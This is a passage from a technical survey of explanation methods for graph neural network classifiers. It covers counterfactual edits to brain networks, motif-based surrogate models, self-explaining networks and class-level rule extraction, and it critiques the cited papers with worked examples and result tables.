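| GraphSHAP-IQ | Scores for nodes and for groups of any size | Queries, the number of layers and a linear readout |
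| Myerson–Taylor | Pairwise scores and several connected groups | Queries |

SubgraphX gives the shortest output, but it works best when a prediction depends on one part of the graph. The Myerson–Taylor explainer is a better choice for a molecule that may contain several toxic groups. Walks suit questions about spread, such as the route of an infection, where the order of steps matters. GraphSHAP-IQ is the best of these methods for checking whether a classifier uses a group as a unit, provided the network meets the method's conditions.

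These methods can also help build a motif list. A researcher could run one of them on a few graphs, pick out recurring structures, and use GRAPHSHAP to score those structures in every graph with node identities.

None of the five methods can attribute a prediction to a missing connection. SubgraphX and GraphSHAP-IQ change node features but not edges, GStarX and the Myerson–Taylor explainer delete nodes, and walks can follow only existing edges.

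## Finding which structures would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For a graph classifier, the explanation is the difference between the input graph and the closest graph that the classifier puts in the other class. Because that difference can include added edges, it can show that a prediction depends on a missing connection.

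### The nearest graph in the other class

Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, treat each brain network as a set of edges E on the same regions. The distance between two networks is the number of edges that appear in only one of them. For a classifier f that returns 0 or 1, the best counterfactual is

$$E^*=\arg\min_{E':\,f(E')=1-f(E)}\;|E\,\triangle\,E'|$$

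For the toy either-edge classifier from earlier, the nearest counterfactual deletes both edges, which are exactly the ones that matter. For the all-three classifier, deleting any one side of the triangle changes the prediction, so there are three equally near counterfactuals, each containing only one of the three relevant edges.

There can be far more ties. Under Lanciano and colleagues' 62-pair rule for 15 brain regions, a child with 80 connected pairs would have to lose 18 for the classification to change. Any 18 would work, so there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ equally near counterfactuals. An edge list would show 18 arbitrary connections, although one sentence about the number of connections among those regions explains the decision exactly.

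### Editing one edge at a time

With 116 regions there are 6,670 pairs and 2⁶⁶⁷⁰ possible networks, so Abrate and Bonchi use a heuristic search that needs only the predicted class:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge, and pick the edge at random. Query the classifier after every five changes, and continue until the class changes.
2. Move back towards the original by undoing some of the changes at random. If the class stays changed, keep the result and undo more next time. Otherwise, restore those changes and undo fewer.
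3. Stop after trying to undo each remaining change on its own, or after 2,000 queries in either phase.

If labelled networks are available, the search can favour edges that are much more common in one class than the other. This needs fewer queries and ends at a similar distance.

Abrate and Bonchi tested the random version on the 101 children from ABIDE, with four kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Median edges changed | Median queries |
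|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | 4 | 141 |
| Contrast subgraphs | 9 | 157 |
| Graph2Vec | 34 | 182 |
| Sub2Vec | 134 | 300 |

The nearest real network in the other class was about 1,000 edges away on average. In a separate test on a simple classifier whose best counterfactuals can be calculated, the counterfactuals found by the search differed from the best ones by 1.83 edges on average, so the heuristic works well.

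For one patient whom a classifier labelled autistic, deleting one edge and adding another was enough to change the label. Abrate and Bonchi argue that smaller changes make better explanations, and that classifiers with nearer counterfactuals are easier to interpret. But these networks have about 665 edges, and a classifier that changes its diagnosis when two or four of them change may simply be fragile, since noise in the scan could plausibly alter that many.

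### Adding and removing dense structures

Abrate, Preti and Bonchi (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density*, argue that single edges are too fine-grained for counterfactual explanations. Their search repeatedly adds a dense structure where the graph is sparse, removes one where the graph is dense, and queries the classifier. It returns the first graph that the classifier assigns to the other class. The user decides what counts as a dense structure.

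The triangle version, TRI, counts the triangles that each node belongs to and scores every pair of nodes by the sum of their two counts. It puts existing edges in one list and missing edges in another. Each round deletes one edge and adds one. Keeping the number of edges constant avoids one way of producing a brain network unlike the training data.

The stated aim is to remove triangles from dense regions and add them in sparse ones, but the printed pseudocode sorts the edges to delete from lowest score to highest and the edges to add from highest to lowest. The conflict appears in a small graph made up of a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the chain 3–4–5–6.

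| | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing edges | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 (score 2) | 4–5, 5–6 (score 0) |
| Missing edges | 1–4 and seven others (score 1) | 4–6 (score 0) |

Meeting the stated aim means deleting a side of the triangle and adding 4–6, which breaks that triangle and forms a new one at the sparse end. A program that takes edges from the front of the printed lists would do the opposite, deleting 4–5 or 5–6 and adding an edge such as 1–4 next to the existing triangle. The printed order matches the aim only if the program takes edges from the end of each list.

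Even in the intended order, TRI still searches edge by edge through a fixed list. It doesn't update the triangle counts as the graph changes. Adding a missing edge with a low score may also close no triangle, because the two nodes it joins may share no neighbour.

**Cliques.** The clique version, CLI, adds and deletes whole groups of fully connected nodes. It ranks nodes by their triangle counts and repeats these steps:

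1. Take the next node from the top of the ranking. Find the cliques around it that cannot be extended, and delete every edge of one of them. The first deletion uses the largest clique, and later ones use the clique that overlaps least with those already deleted.
2. Take the next node from the bottom of the ranking. Choose a group of nodes near it, preferring those that the search has not recently made denser, and connect them all to one another.
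3. Repeat step 2 until the search has added at least as many edges as it deleted, or the class changes.

The pseudocode is also flawed here because it uses the number of deleted edges as the number of nodes to connect. Deleting a five-node clique removes 10 edges, and connecting ten nodes to one another can then add as many as 45 edges. Abrate and colleagues limited the size of the added cliques in their experiments, but the rule is still biased towards large changes.

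A variant called RCLI first ranks the brain's lobes by density and then ranks the regions (nodes) within each lobe, so that the changes fall in fewer lobes. The paper defines density as the number of edges, without dividing by the number of possible edges, so a lobe of 20 regions with 60 of its 190 possible edges ranks above a lobe of eight regions with all 28.

### One patient, three counterfactuals

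Abrate and colleagues compare the methods on patient 9 from the ABIDE children, whom their classifier correctly labels autistic:

| Search | Where it mostly deletes connections | Where it mostly adds connections |
|---|---|---|
| Edge by edge | Across most lobes | Across most lobes |
| Triangles | Occipital lobe | Insula and cingulate gyri |
| Cliques | Frontal lobe only | Posterior fossa |

They interpret the clique result to mean that the classifier would have labelled the patient typically developed if there had been less activation in the frontal lobe and more co-activation involving the posterior fossa, the insula and cingulate gyri, and the temporal lobe.

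This sentence is much easier to read than a list of edges, but it is less precise than the graph behind it. The edges represent correlations between regions, so deleting them means less coordinated activity, not less activity. The paper also prints the sentence in two forms, one with more co-activation "between" the three areas and one with more "in" them, which describe different edits. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* shows that language models can also write sentences from the output of other counterfactual methods, so readable wording is not unique to cliques.

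All three counterfactuals change the label, so they don't contradict one another. A more serious problem is that the classifier's predictions don't depend on which lobe is which. It describes each network by the smallest positive eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from the edges, and compares them with those of its training networks. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the prediction would be the same if the frontal regions swapped all their connections with an equal number of regions elsewhere.

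The sentence is therefore correct about where the search made its edits, but the frontal lobe cannot explain the classifier's decision. An accurate explanation would describe a change in the network's overall shape. For the same reason, the neuroscience studies that Abrate and colleagues cite to support the named lobes are not evidence about this classifier.

A researcher can test such a sentence by making many random edits that fit it, with the same numbers of added and deleted edges, and counting how often the label changes. Repeating this in other lobes would show whether the location matters.

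### Results on seven datasets

The table gives the percentage of networks for which each search found a counterfactual, with class 0 before the slash and class 1 after it:

| Dataset | Average edges | Edge by edge | Triangles | Cliques | Cliques by lobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism (ABIDE children) | 665 | 100 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 96 / 93 |
| Bipolar disorder | 667 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
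| ADHD | 667 | 75 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 98 |
| Marijuana use | 667 | 74 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 56 / 100 | 61 / 100 |
| ADHD, second dataset | 199 | 100 / 87 | 62 / 58 | 53 / 87 | not tested |
| Hyperactivity | 77 | 100 / 91 | 89 / 96 | 100 / 91 | not tested |
| Gender | 48 | 90 / 100 | 90 / 71 | 90 / 100 | not tested |

Triangles work best in the four denser datasets but not in the three sparse ones. Abrate and colleagues attribute the difference to the scarcity of triangles in the sparse datasets. The stopping rule may also contribute, since TRI can run for at most as many rounds as the graph has edges. That is about 48 rounds in the gender dataset, while the edge search was allowed 2,000.

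Abrate and colleagues plot the other two measures as distributions. TRI and the edge search changed similar numbers of edges, and CLI and RCLI changed more. CLI usually needed the fewest queries because each of its steps is large. For one patient in the bipolar dataset, TRI took ten rounds to add 10 edges and delete 10, which is about 3% of a typical network in that dataset.

A different method produced the nearest counterfactuals. It starts from the closest real network in the other class and undoes as many of that network's differences from the original as it can. This method was also among the slowest, and the edges it added were scattered across many lobes.

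Undoing changes after RCLI made little difference, which suggests that its counterfactuals are fragile, although Abrate and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of robustness. The procedure keeps any reversal that preserves the new label, so if it could undo very little, most attempts must have restored the old label. Such a counterfactual lies close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change its class.

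### Is edge distance the right measure?

A search that changes whole structures is bound to do worse on edge distance than one that changes single edges. Suppose a label changes when any three connections in a ten-region clique disappear. The edge search can delete only three, while CLI deletes all 45. Restoring the other 42 would improve CLI's score, but the explanation would then be three scattered edges instead of a clique.

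Abrate and Bonchi argued that a counterfactual should be near the original graph so that it is short to describe and realistic. Edge distance measures both poorly. Listing ten brain regions is enough to specify either five edges that share no regions or a clique of 45 edges, so the larger change can have an equally short description. Another person's brain network can differ by 1,000 edges and still be realistic.

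A small edit can also change the prediction without touching the structure that defines the classes. In BA-2Motifs, the two shapes differ by one edge, because adding a chord to a five-node cycle turns it into a house. In the comparison by Villia and colleagues, a random search changed the prediction for every graph with a single edit, but only 60% of those edits touched the planted shape. The other 40% may still be faithful to the classifier, which could partly be counting edges.

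*Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal* describes the definition of "nearest" as an open question that depends on the domain and the application. When explanations are given in terms of structures, it makes more sense to count the structures changed. How realistic the new graph is and how reliably the stated change alters the label should be reported separately, so that a vague sentence about lobes is not ranked first merely because it is short. Edge distance is still a fair way to compare two searches that use the same vocabulary.

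### Beyond edge deletion

Many counterfactual methods for graph neural networks only delete edges. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of this on a dataset of graphs that either contain cycles or are trees, which have none. Deleting edges can break a cycle but cannot create one, and a deletion-only method changed the prediction for 50% of the graphs. The paper's method, XPlore, uses the classifier's gradients to add edges, delete edges and alter node features, and it changed the prediction for all of them.

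However, XPlore's edits averaged 2.7 times the number of structural elements in the original graph, even though adding any one edge to a tree creates a cycle. The deletion-only method's edits averaged 0.75 times that number. De Sanctis and colleagues propose judging counterfactuals partly by how similar their embeddings (numerical summaries of whole graphs) are to those of the originals. This could identify large edits that preserve a graph's general character, but it depends on what the embeddings capture. The researchers acknowledge that some of XPlore's counterfactuals still look unlike real members of the target class, and that XPlore may produce chemically impossible molecules.

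Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026), in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, come closer to editing structures. Their method, DR-CFGNN, uses SubgraphX to find the subgraph behind the prediction and deletes some of its edges. A second network, trained to predict missing edges in graphs of a given class, then proposes additions that would complete a pattern of the target class. The table compares it with a random search, a deletion-only method (CF²) and a method that generates graphs by diffusion (D4Explainer):

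| Method | BA-2Motifs: predictions changed | Average edits | Edits touching the planted shape | BBBP molecules: predictions changed | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 100% | 1.0 | 60% | 65% | 1.6 |
| CF² | 79% | 5.1 | 59% | 22% | 2.1 |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.7 | 44% | 90% | 10.5 |
| DR-CFGNN | 92% | 1.3 | 88% | 79% | 2.9 |

DR-CFGNN offers the best balance of these four, though the averages cover only the graphs on which each method succeeded. Its edits were also fairly stable. When Villia and colleagues added slight noise to the graphs and searched again, the overlap between the old and new edits (1 means identical) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across seven datasets. For RSGG-CE, another method that can add edges, the overlap never exceeded 0.07. However, DR-CFGNN changed fewer than half of the predictions on two datasets of sentences.

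For brain networks, *CFBrainAug* (Qiao and Li, 2026) starts from the most similar real network with the opposite diagnosis. A neural network then adjusts this starting network to resemble the original person's, while encouraging it to divide into eight modules, which are groups of regions with dense internal connections. The penalty that encourages this division reaches zero only if the network splits into eight disconnected pieces, so it pushes towards more separation than a working brain is likely to have.

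Only 60% of the generated networks had the intended number of modules. Only 66.9% changed the classifier's label, because the training objective does not include the classifier, so the remaining third are not counterfactuals for it. The generated networks were more useful as training data, and adding them raised diagnostic accuracy at one ABIDE site from 66.3% to 74.1%.

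## Fitting a model that works on motifs

Most of the methods so far change the input graph and measure how the classifier's output changes. Another approach is to train a second model that takes motifs as input. This model can imitate a trained classifier, so that its weights serve as an explanation, but it may reach the same predictions in a different way. It can also replace the classifier, which avoids that problem because it then makes the predictions itself. However, a replacement may be less accurate, and its last step may be as hard to interpret as the network it replaced.

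### Rebuilding a prediction from motifs

MotifExplainer cuts a graph into motifs and tries to rebuild the classifier's prediction from them. Yu and Gao split the trained classifier into the layers that produce the pooled vector and the final layers that turn this vector into a prediction. Both parts stay fixed while the method learns a matrix W:

1. Run the whole graph through the first part to get its pooled vector h.
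2. Run each motif through the same layers on its own, as if it were a complete graph, to get a vector $m_j$.
3. Score each motif by $s_j=m_j^{\top}Wh$, and convert the scores to attention weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each motif vector by its weight and add the results to get a substitute vector h′.
5. Run the final layers on h′, and adjust W so that the new prediction moves closer to the original one.

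$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad h'=\sum_j\alpha_j m_j$$

All graphs share one matrix W, so explaining a new graph requires no further training. The explanation includes a motif if its weight exceeds σ/t, where t is the number of motifs in the graph and the user chooses σ.

Suppose nitrobenzene's four motifs under the cycle rule have weights of 0.10 for the ring, 0.20 for the carbon–nitrogen bond and 0.35 for each nitrogen–oxygen bond. With σ = 1, the threshold is 0.25 and the explanation consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Raising σ to 2 raises the threshold to 0.5, which leaves the explanation empty. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds always get equal weights because each is the same two-atom graph by itself. A nitrogen–oxygen bond elsewhere in the molecule would get that weight too, even if the classifier responds only to nitro groups.

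Yu and Gao compared MotifExplainer with SubgraphX and three methods that score edges. The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability when only the explanation, about 30% of the edges, is kept. A smaller drop is better, and a negative number means the probability rose.

| Dataset | MotifExplainer | SubgraphX | Best edge method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.031 | 0.287 | 0.221 |
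| PTC | 0.129 | 0.227 | 0.349 |
| NCI1 | 0.115 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| PROTEINS | −0.030 | 0.021 | 0.435 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.101 | 0.167 | 0.127 |

On Mutagenicity, raising σ from 1 to 2 shrank the explanations from 60% of the edges to 20%, and the fall in probability stayed between 0.025 and 0.054. After 363 seconds of preparation, the method took 0.02 seconds per molecule, compared with 97 seconds for SubgraphX.

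The training target is unclear. The text describes comparing the rebuilt prediction with the classifier's own prediction, but the pseudocode computes the loss from the true labels. A program that followed the pseudocode would partly learn which motifs indicate mutagenicity in the data, whether or not the classifier uses them.

### Why a matching prediction is not enough

Different sets of motifs can rebuild the same prediction. Suppose the pooled vector is a single number, which is 6 for the whole graph, and that motifs A, B and C on their own give 10, 2 and 6. Weights of ½, ½ and 0 rebuild the 6 exactly, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The training loss is the same in both cases, but the first explanation consists of A and B and the second only of C.

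Real pooled vectors are longer (64 numbers in Yu and Gao's networks), and one matrix W has to work for thousands of graphs, which rules out many coincidental matches. MotifExplainer could still pick the wrong motif if it nearly always occurs together with the one the classifier uses. Also, the classifier passes messages between the ring and the nitro group before pooling, while MotifExplainer rebuilds the vector by processing the two separately and averaging the results.

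The probabilities in the table come from running the classifier itself on the selected edges, so they are better evidence than a matching rebuilt prediction. They show that these edges are enough to preserve the prediction. Yu and Gao do not measure what happens when the selected motifs are removed, so another part of the graph might also be enough.

### A linear imitation of the classifier

*GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier across a whole dataset. The surrogate's inputs are the frequencies of the 29 graphlets with three to five nodes. Each frequency is a graphlet's share of all connected groups with the same number of nodes. The surrogate multiplies the frequencies by weights, adds a constant for each class and converts the totals to probabilities. It has no hidden layer, so a reader can inspect every weight.

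The triangle with a tail from the background section contains three connected groups of three nodes. One is a triangle and two are paths, so the frequency of triangles is ⅓ and that of paths is ⅔. In the square, all such groups are paths. If triangles have a weight of 6, paths a weight of 0, and the constant is −1, the log-odds are 6 × ⅓ − 1 = 1 for the triangle with a tail and −1 for the square. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, the same as those of the two-layer network in the background section.

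That network cannot detect triangles, and it gives a probability of almost 1 to both a graph of two separate triangles and a six-node ring. The surrogate matches the network perfectly on the two graphs used to fit it, and attributes the difference between those graphs to a triangle. It gives the two separate triangles 0.99 but is badly wrong about the ring, giving it only 0.27.

To explain a class, GNNAnatomy multiplies each graphlet's average frequency in that class by its weight, adds the constant and reports the graphlet with the highest result. It also reports other graphlets whose weighted frequencies correlate strongly with the first. Because the frequencies for each size add up to 1, surrogates with different weights can make the same predictions but rank the graphlets differently. In the example, adding 9 to both weights and subtracting 9 from the constant leaves every prediction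 unchanged. But for the triangle with a tail, the weighted frequencies change from 2 for the triangle and 0 for the path to 5 and 6, so the path becomes the explanation. The classifier's predictions do not determine which of these surrogates training will produce.

Lu and colleagues ran several checks on a graph convolutional network with four layers:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the edges in the explanatory graphlets, or remove all the others | Each explanation passed at least one of the two tests |
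| Compare the network's vectors for whole graphs with those for graphs reduced to the explanatory graphlets | Similar for most classes, but not for wheels in an artificial dataset or for cycles in BA-2Motifs |
| Refit the surrogate ten times on BA-2Motifs with the triangle and 15 randomly chosen graphlets | The triangle came first five times, and a triangle with a tail came first the other five |

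The ten refits are reassuring about the ranking on this dataset. But every refit included the triangle, so they do not show what the surrogate would output if the relevant structure were missing from its input.

Lu and colleagues also measured how closely the surrogate's probabilities match the network's for each graph, which is the most direct test of imitation. For their timing figures, they counted the surrogate as trained once it classified more than 80% of each class correctly, a much looser standard than close agreement with the network's probabilities.

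On BA-2Motifs, the surrogate associates the house class with triangles, and Lu and colleagues warn that the network might label any graph with a triangle as a house. This is a useful hypothesis, but a network that counts edges could lead to the same surrogate, because only houses contain triangles in this dataset and they also have one more edge than cycles. Adding a triangle to the random part of a graph that contains a cycle, while deleting edges elsewhere to keep the total constant, would help separate the two possibilities.

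For the 188 molecules of MUTAG, Lu and colleagues added a six-node ring to the list of motifs and report that the surrogate found the ring together with NO₂ and NH₂ groups. But they had removed all atom types and given every node the same features, so the surrogate could find only shapes, such as a node with two neighbours, which a person then had to interpret as nitro or amino groups. The drawings also showed that non-mutagenic molecules contain these structures, but fewer of them.

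### Motif inputs with a neural last step

A model that makes its own predictions from motifs is not explaining a separate classifier, so it cannot misrepresent one. How much a reader learns from it depends on what it does with the motifs it finds.

Jeon and Park (2025), in *GDLNN*, describe patterns in a small programming language. A pattern lists nodes, edges and the permitted range for each feature, for example a node with a value between 3 and 4 that points to a node with a value of 2. Training starts from an exact description of each training graph and generalises it step by step, by dropping a node or edge or by widening a range. The search keeps the change that gives the best score:

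$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{matching graphs in the class}}{\text{matching graphs in all classes}+\varepsilon}$$

The setting ε controls whether rare patterns score higher than common ones. If ε is 0.1, a pattern that matches only one graph, in the right class, scores 1/1.1 = 0.91, while one that matches 40 graphs in the class and 10 outside it scores 0.80. If ε is 1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.78.

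GDLNN then represents each graph as a list of 1s and 0s showing which patterns it matches, and an ordinary neural network classifies the list. Readers cannot follow how that network reaches its decisions, so Jeon and Park use LIME to find the important patterns. GDLNN therefore still needs a surrogate model to explain it, although the surrogate starts from readable inputs. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 patterns, and the longer lists are too long to explain much. An earlier model, PL4XGL, avoids this step by classifying each graph with a single pattern, but its accuracy on Mutagenicity was 76.9%, compared with 81.1% for GDLNN.

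*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns its structures during training instead of relying on ones mined beforehand. The network assigns each node to clusters with a strength between 0 and 1, then processes the graph once per cluster, weighting the edges according to those strengths. It pools each cluster into a vector, and a small network turns that vector into an importance score between 0 and 1. The list of scores determines the prediction. Extra terms in the training loss favor clusters that are connected and assignments that consistently put similar nodes in the same cluster.

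In one of their artificial datasets, a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house, but not both. In one example, a single cluster contained both the grid and the house, with an importance score of 0.76. Three clusters covering the random part of the graph scored between 0.55 and 0.74. These scores are hard to interpret, partly because the training doesn't require a high score to mean that a cluster matters.

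A further test suggests that much of the information is in the importance scores. Magister and colleagues converted the cluster vectors to concepts and trained a decision tree to predict the label from them. On the dataset with grids and houses, the tree was right for 57% of graphs, and adding the scores raised this to 82%. On Mutagenicity, adding them raised accuracy from 57% to 77%. A reader who sees the clusters without their scores therefore has little basis for predicting what the network will do.

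### Last steps that a reader can follow

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, use no neural network at all. Their model, SymGraph, works as follows:

1. For each node, take the part of the graph within a few steps and compute a code for its shape.
2. Group the nodes in this neighbourhood that occupy interchangeable positions, and summarise the features of each group.
3. Sort the summaries with a small decision tree for that shape. A shape and a leaf of its tree together form a local pattern.
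4. Count how often each local pattern occurs in the graph, and classify the graph from the counts with another decision tree or with a random forest, which combines many trees.

The one-step neighbourhood of the nitrogen in a nitro group is a star, summarised as one nitrogen at the centre with one carbon and two oxygens around it. A final rule could then be that a molecule is mutagenic if this pattern occurs at least once.

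SymGraph can also distinguish the two triangles from the six-node ring, which standard message passing cannot do. Each node's one-step neighbourhood is a triangle in the first graph and a three-node path in the second. The codes still have limits because they come from Weisfeiler–Leman colouring. For example, a hub joined to every node of two triangles gets the same code as a hub joined to every node of a six-node ring, although the outer nodes' codes differ.

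Graph additive models give up rules in favour of a sum. AMIGA, from Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, first selects small patterns that occur more often than in randomly rewired graphs. It then computes a raw score from each node's features $x_v$ and from $c_v$, which records how many copies of each pattern contain the node:

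$$s(G)=\beta_0+\sum_{v}\bigl[F(x_v)+S(c_v)+A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\bigr]$$

F is the contribution of the features, S is the contribution of the structure, and the product captures the interaction between features and structure. Each of the four functions is a sum of single-variable curves or lookup tables, which a reader can plot.

In one molecule from Mutagenicity, the features contributed −0.70, the structure 0.12 and the interactions −2.25. Adding the constant of 0.67 gives −2.16, or a probability of about 0.10 for the positive class. Most of the interaction came from three bromine atoms, each of which contributed −0.64 in combination with the same motif. These numbers add up exactly to the model's output, without a surrogate model.

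The totals for features, structure and interactions are unique once the model fixes a baseline, but Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that the same total interaction could be divided differently among pairs of features and motifs. The −0.64 therefore describes one fitted version of the model. They also warn that a contribution is not the effect of deleting a motif. For example, deleting a bromine atom would also change the pattern counts of nearby atoms.

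### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Each study trained its own ordinary graph neural networks for comparison. The table pairs each replacement with the best of these on three datasets. AMIGA's figures are AUC values, and the rest are accuracies.

| Model | Mutagenicity: model / best network | NCI1: model / best network | PROTEINS: model / best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDLNN | 81.1% / 81.0% | 83.3% / 81.3% | 68.1% / 72.8% |
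| SymGraph, decision tree | 81.4% / 83.0% | 76.8% / 81.2% | 72.9% / 72.3% |
| SymGraph, random forest | 84.8% / 83.0% | 84.7% / 81.2% | 78.9% / 72.3% |
| AMIGA | 0.828 / 0.868 | 0.768 / 0.868 | 0.733 / 0.811 |

The two most readable models, the single decision tree and AMIGA, perform worse than the ordinary networks on Mutagenicity and NCI1. GDLNN and the random forest match or beat the networks on both datasets, but their last steps are harder to follow. Geng and colleagues explain the forest by ranking its most important patterns, but this ranking does not show how the trees combine them.

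Subgraph Concept Networks scored 80.5% on Mutagenicity, while two simpler concept-based networks scored 78.8% and 79.7% and a prototype-based network scored 78.4%. Magister and colleagues did not include an ordinary network in the comparison. On the dataset with grids and houses, their network scored 89.5% and the prototype-based network scored 100%.

Small differences mean little, partly because results for the ordinary networks depend on how researchers set them up. On BA-2Motifs, a graph convolutional network reached 99.8% in Jeon and Park's study, where each node's number of neighbours was an input feature, and 58.3% in Geng and colleagues' study. SymGraph's speed advantage is clearer. On Mutagenicity, it took about 350 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a rule-based neural network called LogiX-GIN took about 7,300 seconds.

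Some of the decision tree's accuracy comes from counting how often each local pattern occurs. When Geng and colleagues recorded only whether each pattern was present, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 66.7% on PROTEINS, but only from 81.4% to 80.1% on Mutagenicity. An explanation that lists a motif without the number of copies that matters may therefore leave out part of the rule.

### What self-explaining networks optimise for

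A typical self-explaining network computes f(q(G)), where the extractor q selects a subgraph of the input graph G and the classifier f predicts from it. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) work out which subgraphs training favours in such networks. They call a subgraph a trivial explanation if it receives the same label as the whole graph and no smaller subgraph does.

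Their first theorem assumes that the network always predicts correctly, that its extractor makes a yes-or-no choice for each edge, and that f would return the true label for any graph. Under these conditions, the training loss reaches its minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial, because the prediction error is already as low as possible and only the penalty on the size of the subgraph is left to reduce.

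Whether this is adequate depends on the task. The standard is a prime implicant explanation, a minimal subgraph that guarantees the label no matter which other parts of the graph are restored. Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations meet this standard for positive graphs when the rule is that the graph must contain some pattern. If a molecule is mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group, the smallest sufficient subgraph is one nitro group, and restoring other atoms and bonds cannot change the label.

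The proof uses subgraphs that keep all the edges between the chosen nodes, whereas many extractors choose individual edges. The difference matters if the pattern requires an edge to be absent. Suppose the rule requires three nodes joined by exactly two edges, and the graph consists of such a path and a separate triangle. Two sides of the triangle satisfy the rule on their own, so they are a trivial explanation, but restoring the third side breaks the pattern.

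For other rules, trivial explanations can hide what the classifier does. Azzolin and colleagues compare one classifier that looks for at least one edge with another that requires every node to have an edge. For a triangle, the explanations are:

| Rule | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has an edge | Any one edge | Any one edge |
| No node is isolated | Any one edge | Any two edges |

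A single edge satisfies the second rule when its two nodes are the whole graph, but not once the third node is added back without an edge, so the prime implicant needs two edges. The two classifiers have identical trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so collecting explanations from a whole class would not reveal the difference between them either. In a graph of three nodes where only nodes 1 and 2 are connected, the second rule fails because node 3 is isolated. Yet any of the three nodes on its own is a trivial explanation, because a single node is always isolated.

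Prime implicant explanations are more informative, but they can be large and hard to compute. Under the second rule, each explanation must include an edge at every node, so an explanation for a molecule of 30 atoms contains at least 15 bonds.

Even with a simple motif rule, a trivial explanation can leave out a relevant motif. In p-dinitrobenzene, the smallest sufficient subgraph contains only one of the two nitro groups, and removing it does not change the label because the other group remains. Azzolin and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it is sufficient and necessary, so this one scores zero for both necessity and faithfulness.

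One proposal is to add a second, readable model that ignores edges. It could handle a rule about the number of nodes of a certain type, for example, while the subgraph extractor looks for motifs. On three artificial and five real datasets, these combined models were at least as accurate as standard self-explaining networks.

In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that learn typical subgraphs for each class. They masked the subgraphs with the highest weights and concluded that neither network's subgraphs faithfully explain its predictions for a class. Their own network, GraphOracle, gives each subgraph a weight for each class, based on how close the subgraph's vector is to the whole graph's vector. The two vectors can be close even if the graph doesn't contain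 the subgraph, so these weights need the same masking test.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines a more basic failure: an explanation can be unrelated to the reason for a prediction. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that self-explaining networks can be unfaithful. In a constructed example, every molecule in a dataset contains carbon and hydrogen. The extractor processes the whole molecule and selects one carbon atom if it finds a nitro group, and one hydrogen atom otherwise. The classifier learns that carbon means mutagenic and hydrogen means non-mutagenic.

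This network can be perfectly accurate, and its explanations are as small as possible and fully determine the prediction. But a carbon atom does not explain why a molecule is mutagenic, since the extractor has already classified the molecule and selects the atom only to signal the class. The 2025 theorem excludes this case by assuming that f returns the true label for any graph, including a single carbon atom. A researcher can expose the signal by deleting the nitro group, which lies outside the explanation, and running the whole network again. The extractor then selects a hydrogen atom instead of a carbon, and the prediction changes.

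## Writing rules for a whole class

The Mutagenicity dataset contains 2,401 mutagenic molecules, too many for a reader to study one explanation at a time. A class-level rule replaces those explanations with one statement, such as "class 1 if the graph contains P and not Q". Self-explaining models such as SymGraph use such rules to make their predictions. The methods in this section derive rules for an already trained classifier without changing it.

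### Generating a typical graph

XGNN, from 2020, describes a class with a picture instead of a rule. It uses reinforcement learning to build an artificial graph that the classifier assigns to the chosen class with high confidence. The user has to supply rules about which graphs are valid. MAGE, which Yu and Gao published in 2025, assembles its graphs from motifs typical of the class, so that the results are more likely to be valid molecules. (It is unrelated to Bui and colleagues' explainer of the same name.)

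A single drawing can't show whether the classifier needs all of the drawing's parts or only one, or that some other part must be absent. The artificial dataset BAMultiShapes illustrates this limit. It consists of 1,000 random graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes, and to class 0 if it contains none, one or all three. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) ran XGNN on a classifier for this dataset in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, and it found no graph that the classifier assigned to class 0 with a probability of at least 0.5. They had barely adapted XGNN's code, which its developers wrote for Mutagenicity, so better settings might have helped.

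### GLGExplainer: from fragments to a formula

Azzolin and colleagues' own method, GLGExplainer, starts from explanations of single graphs:

1. Run PGExplainer on every graph, drop the edges with low weights, and treat each connected piece that remains as a fragment.
2. Convert each fragment into a vector with a small graph neural network.
3. Assign each vector to the nearest of m prototypes. A prototype is a vector that training moves towards a cluster of similar fragments.
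4. Describe each graph by a list of 1s and 0s that records which prototypes its fragments belong to.
5. Train a small network to predict the classifier's output from this list, and extract a Boolean formula from it.

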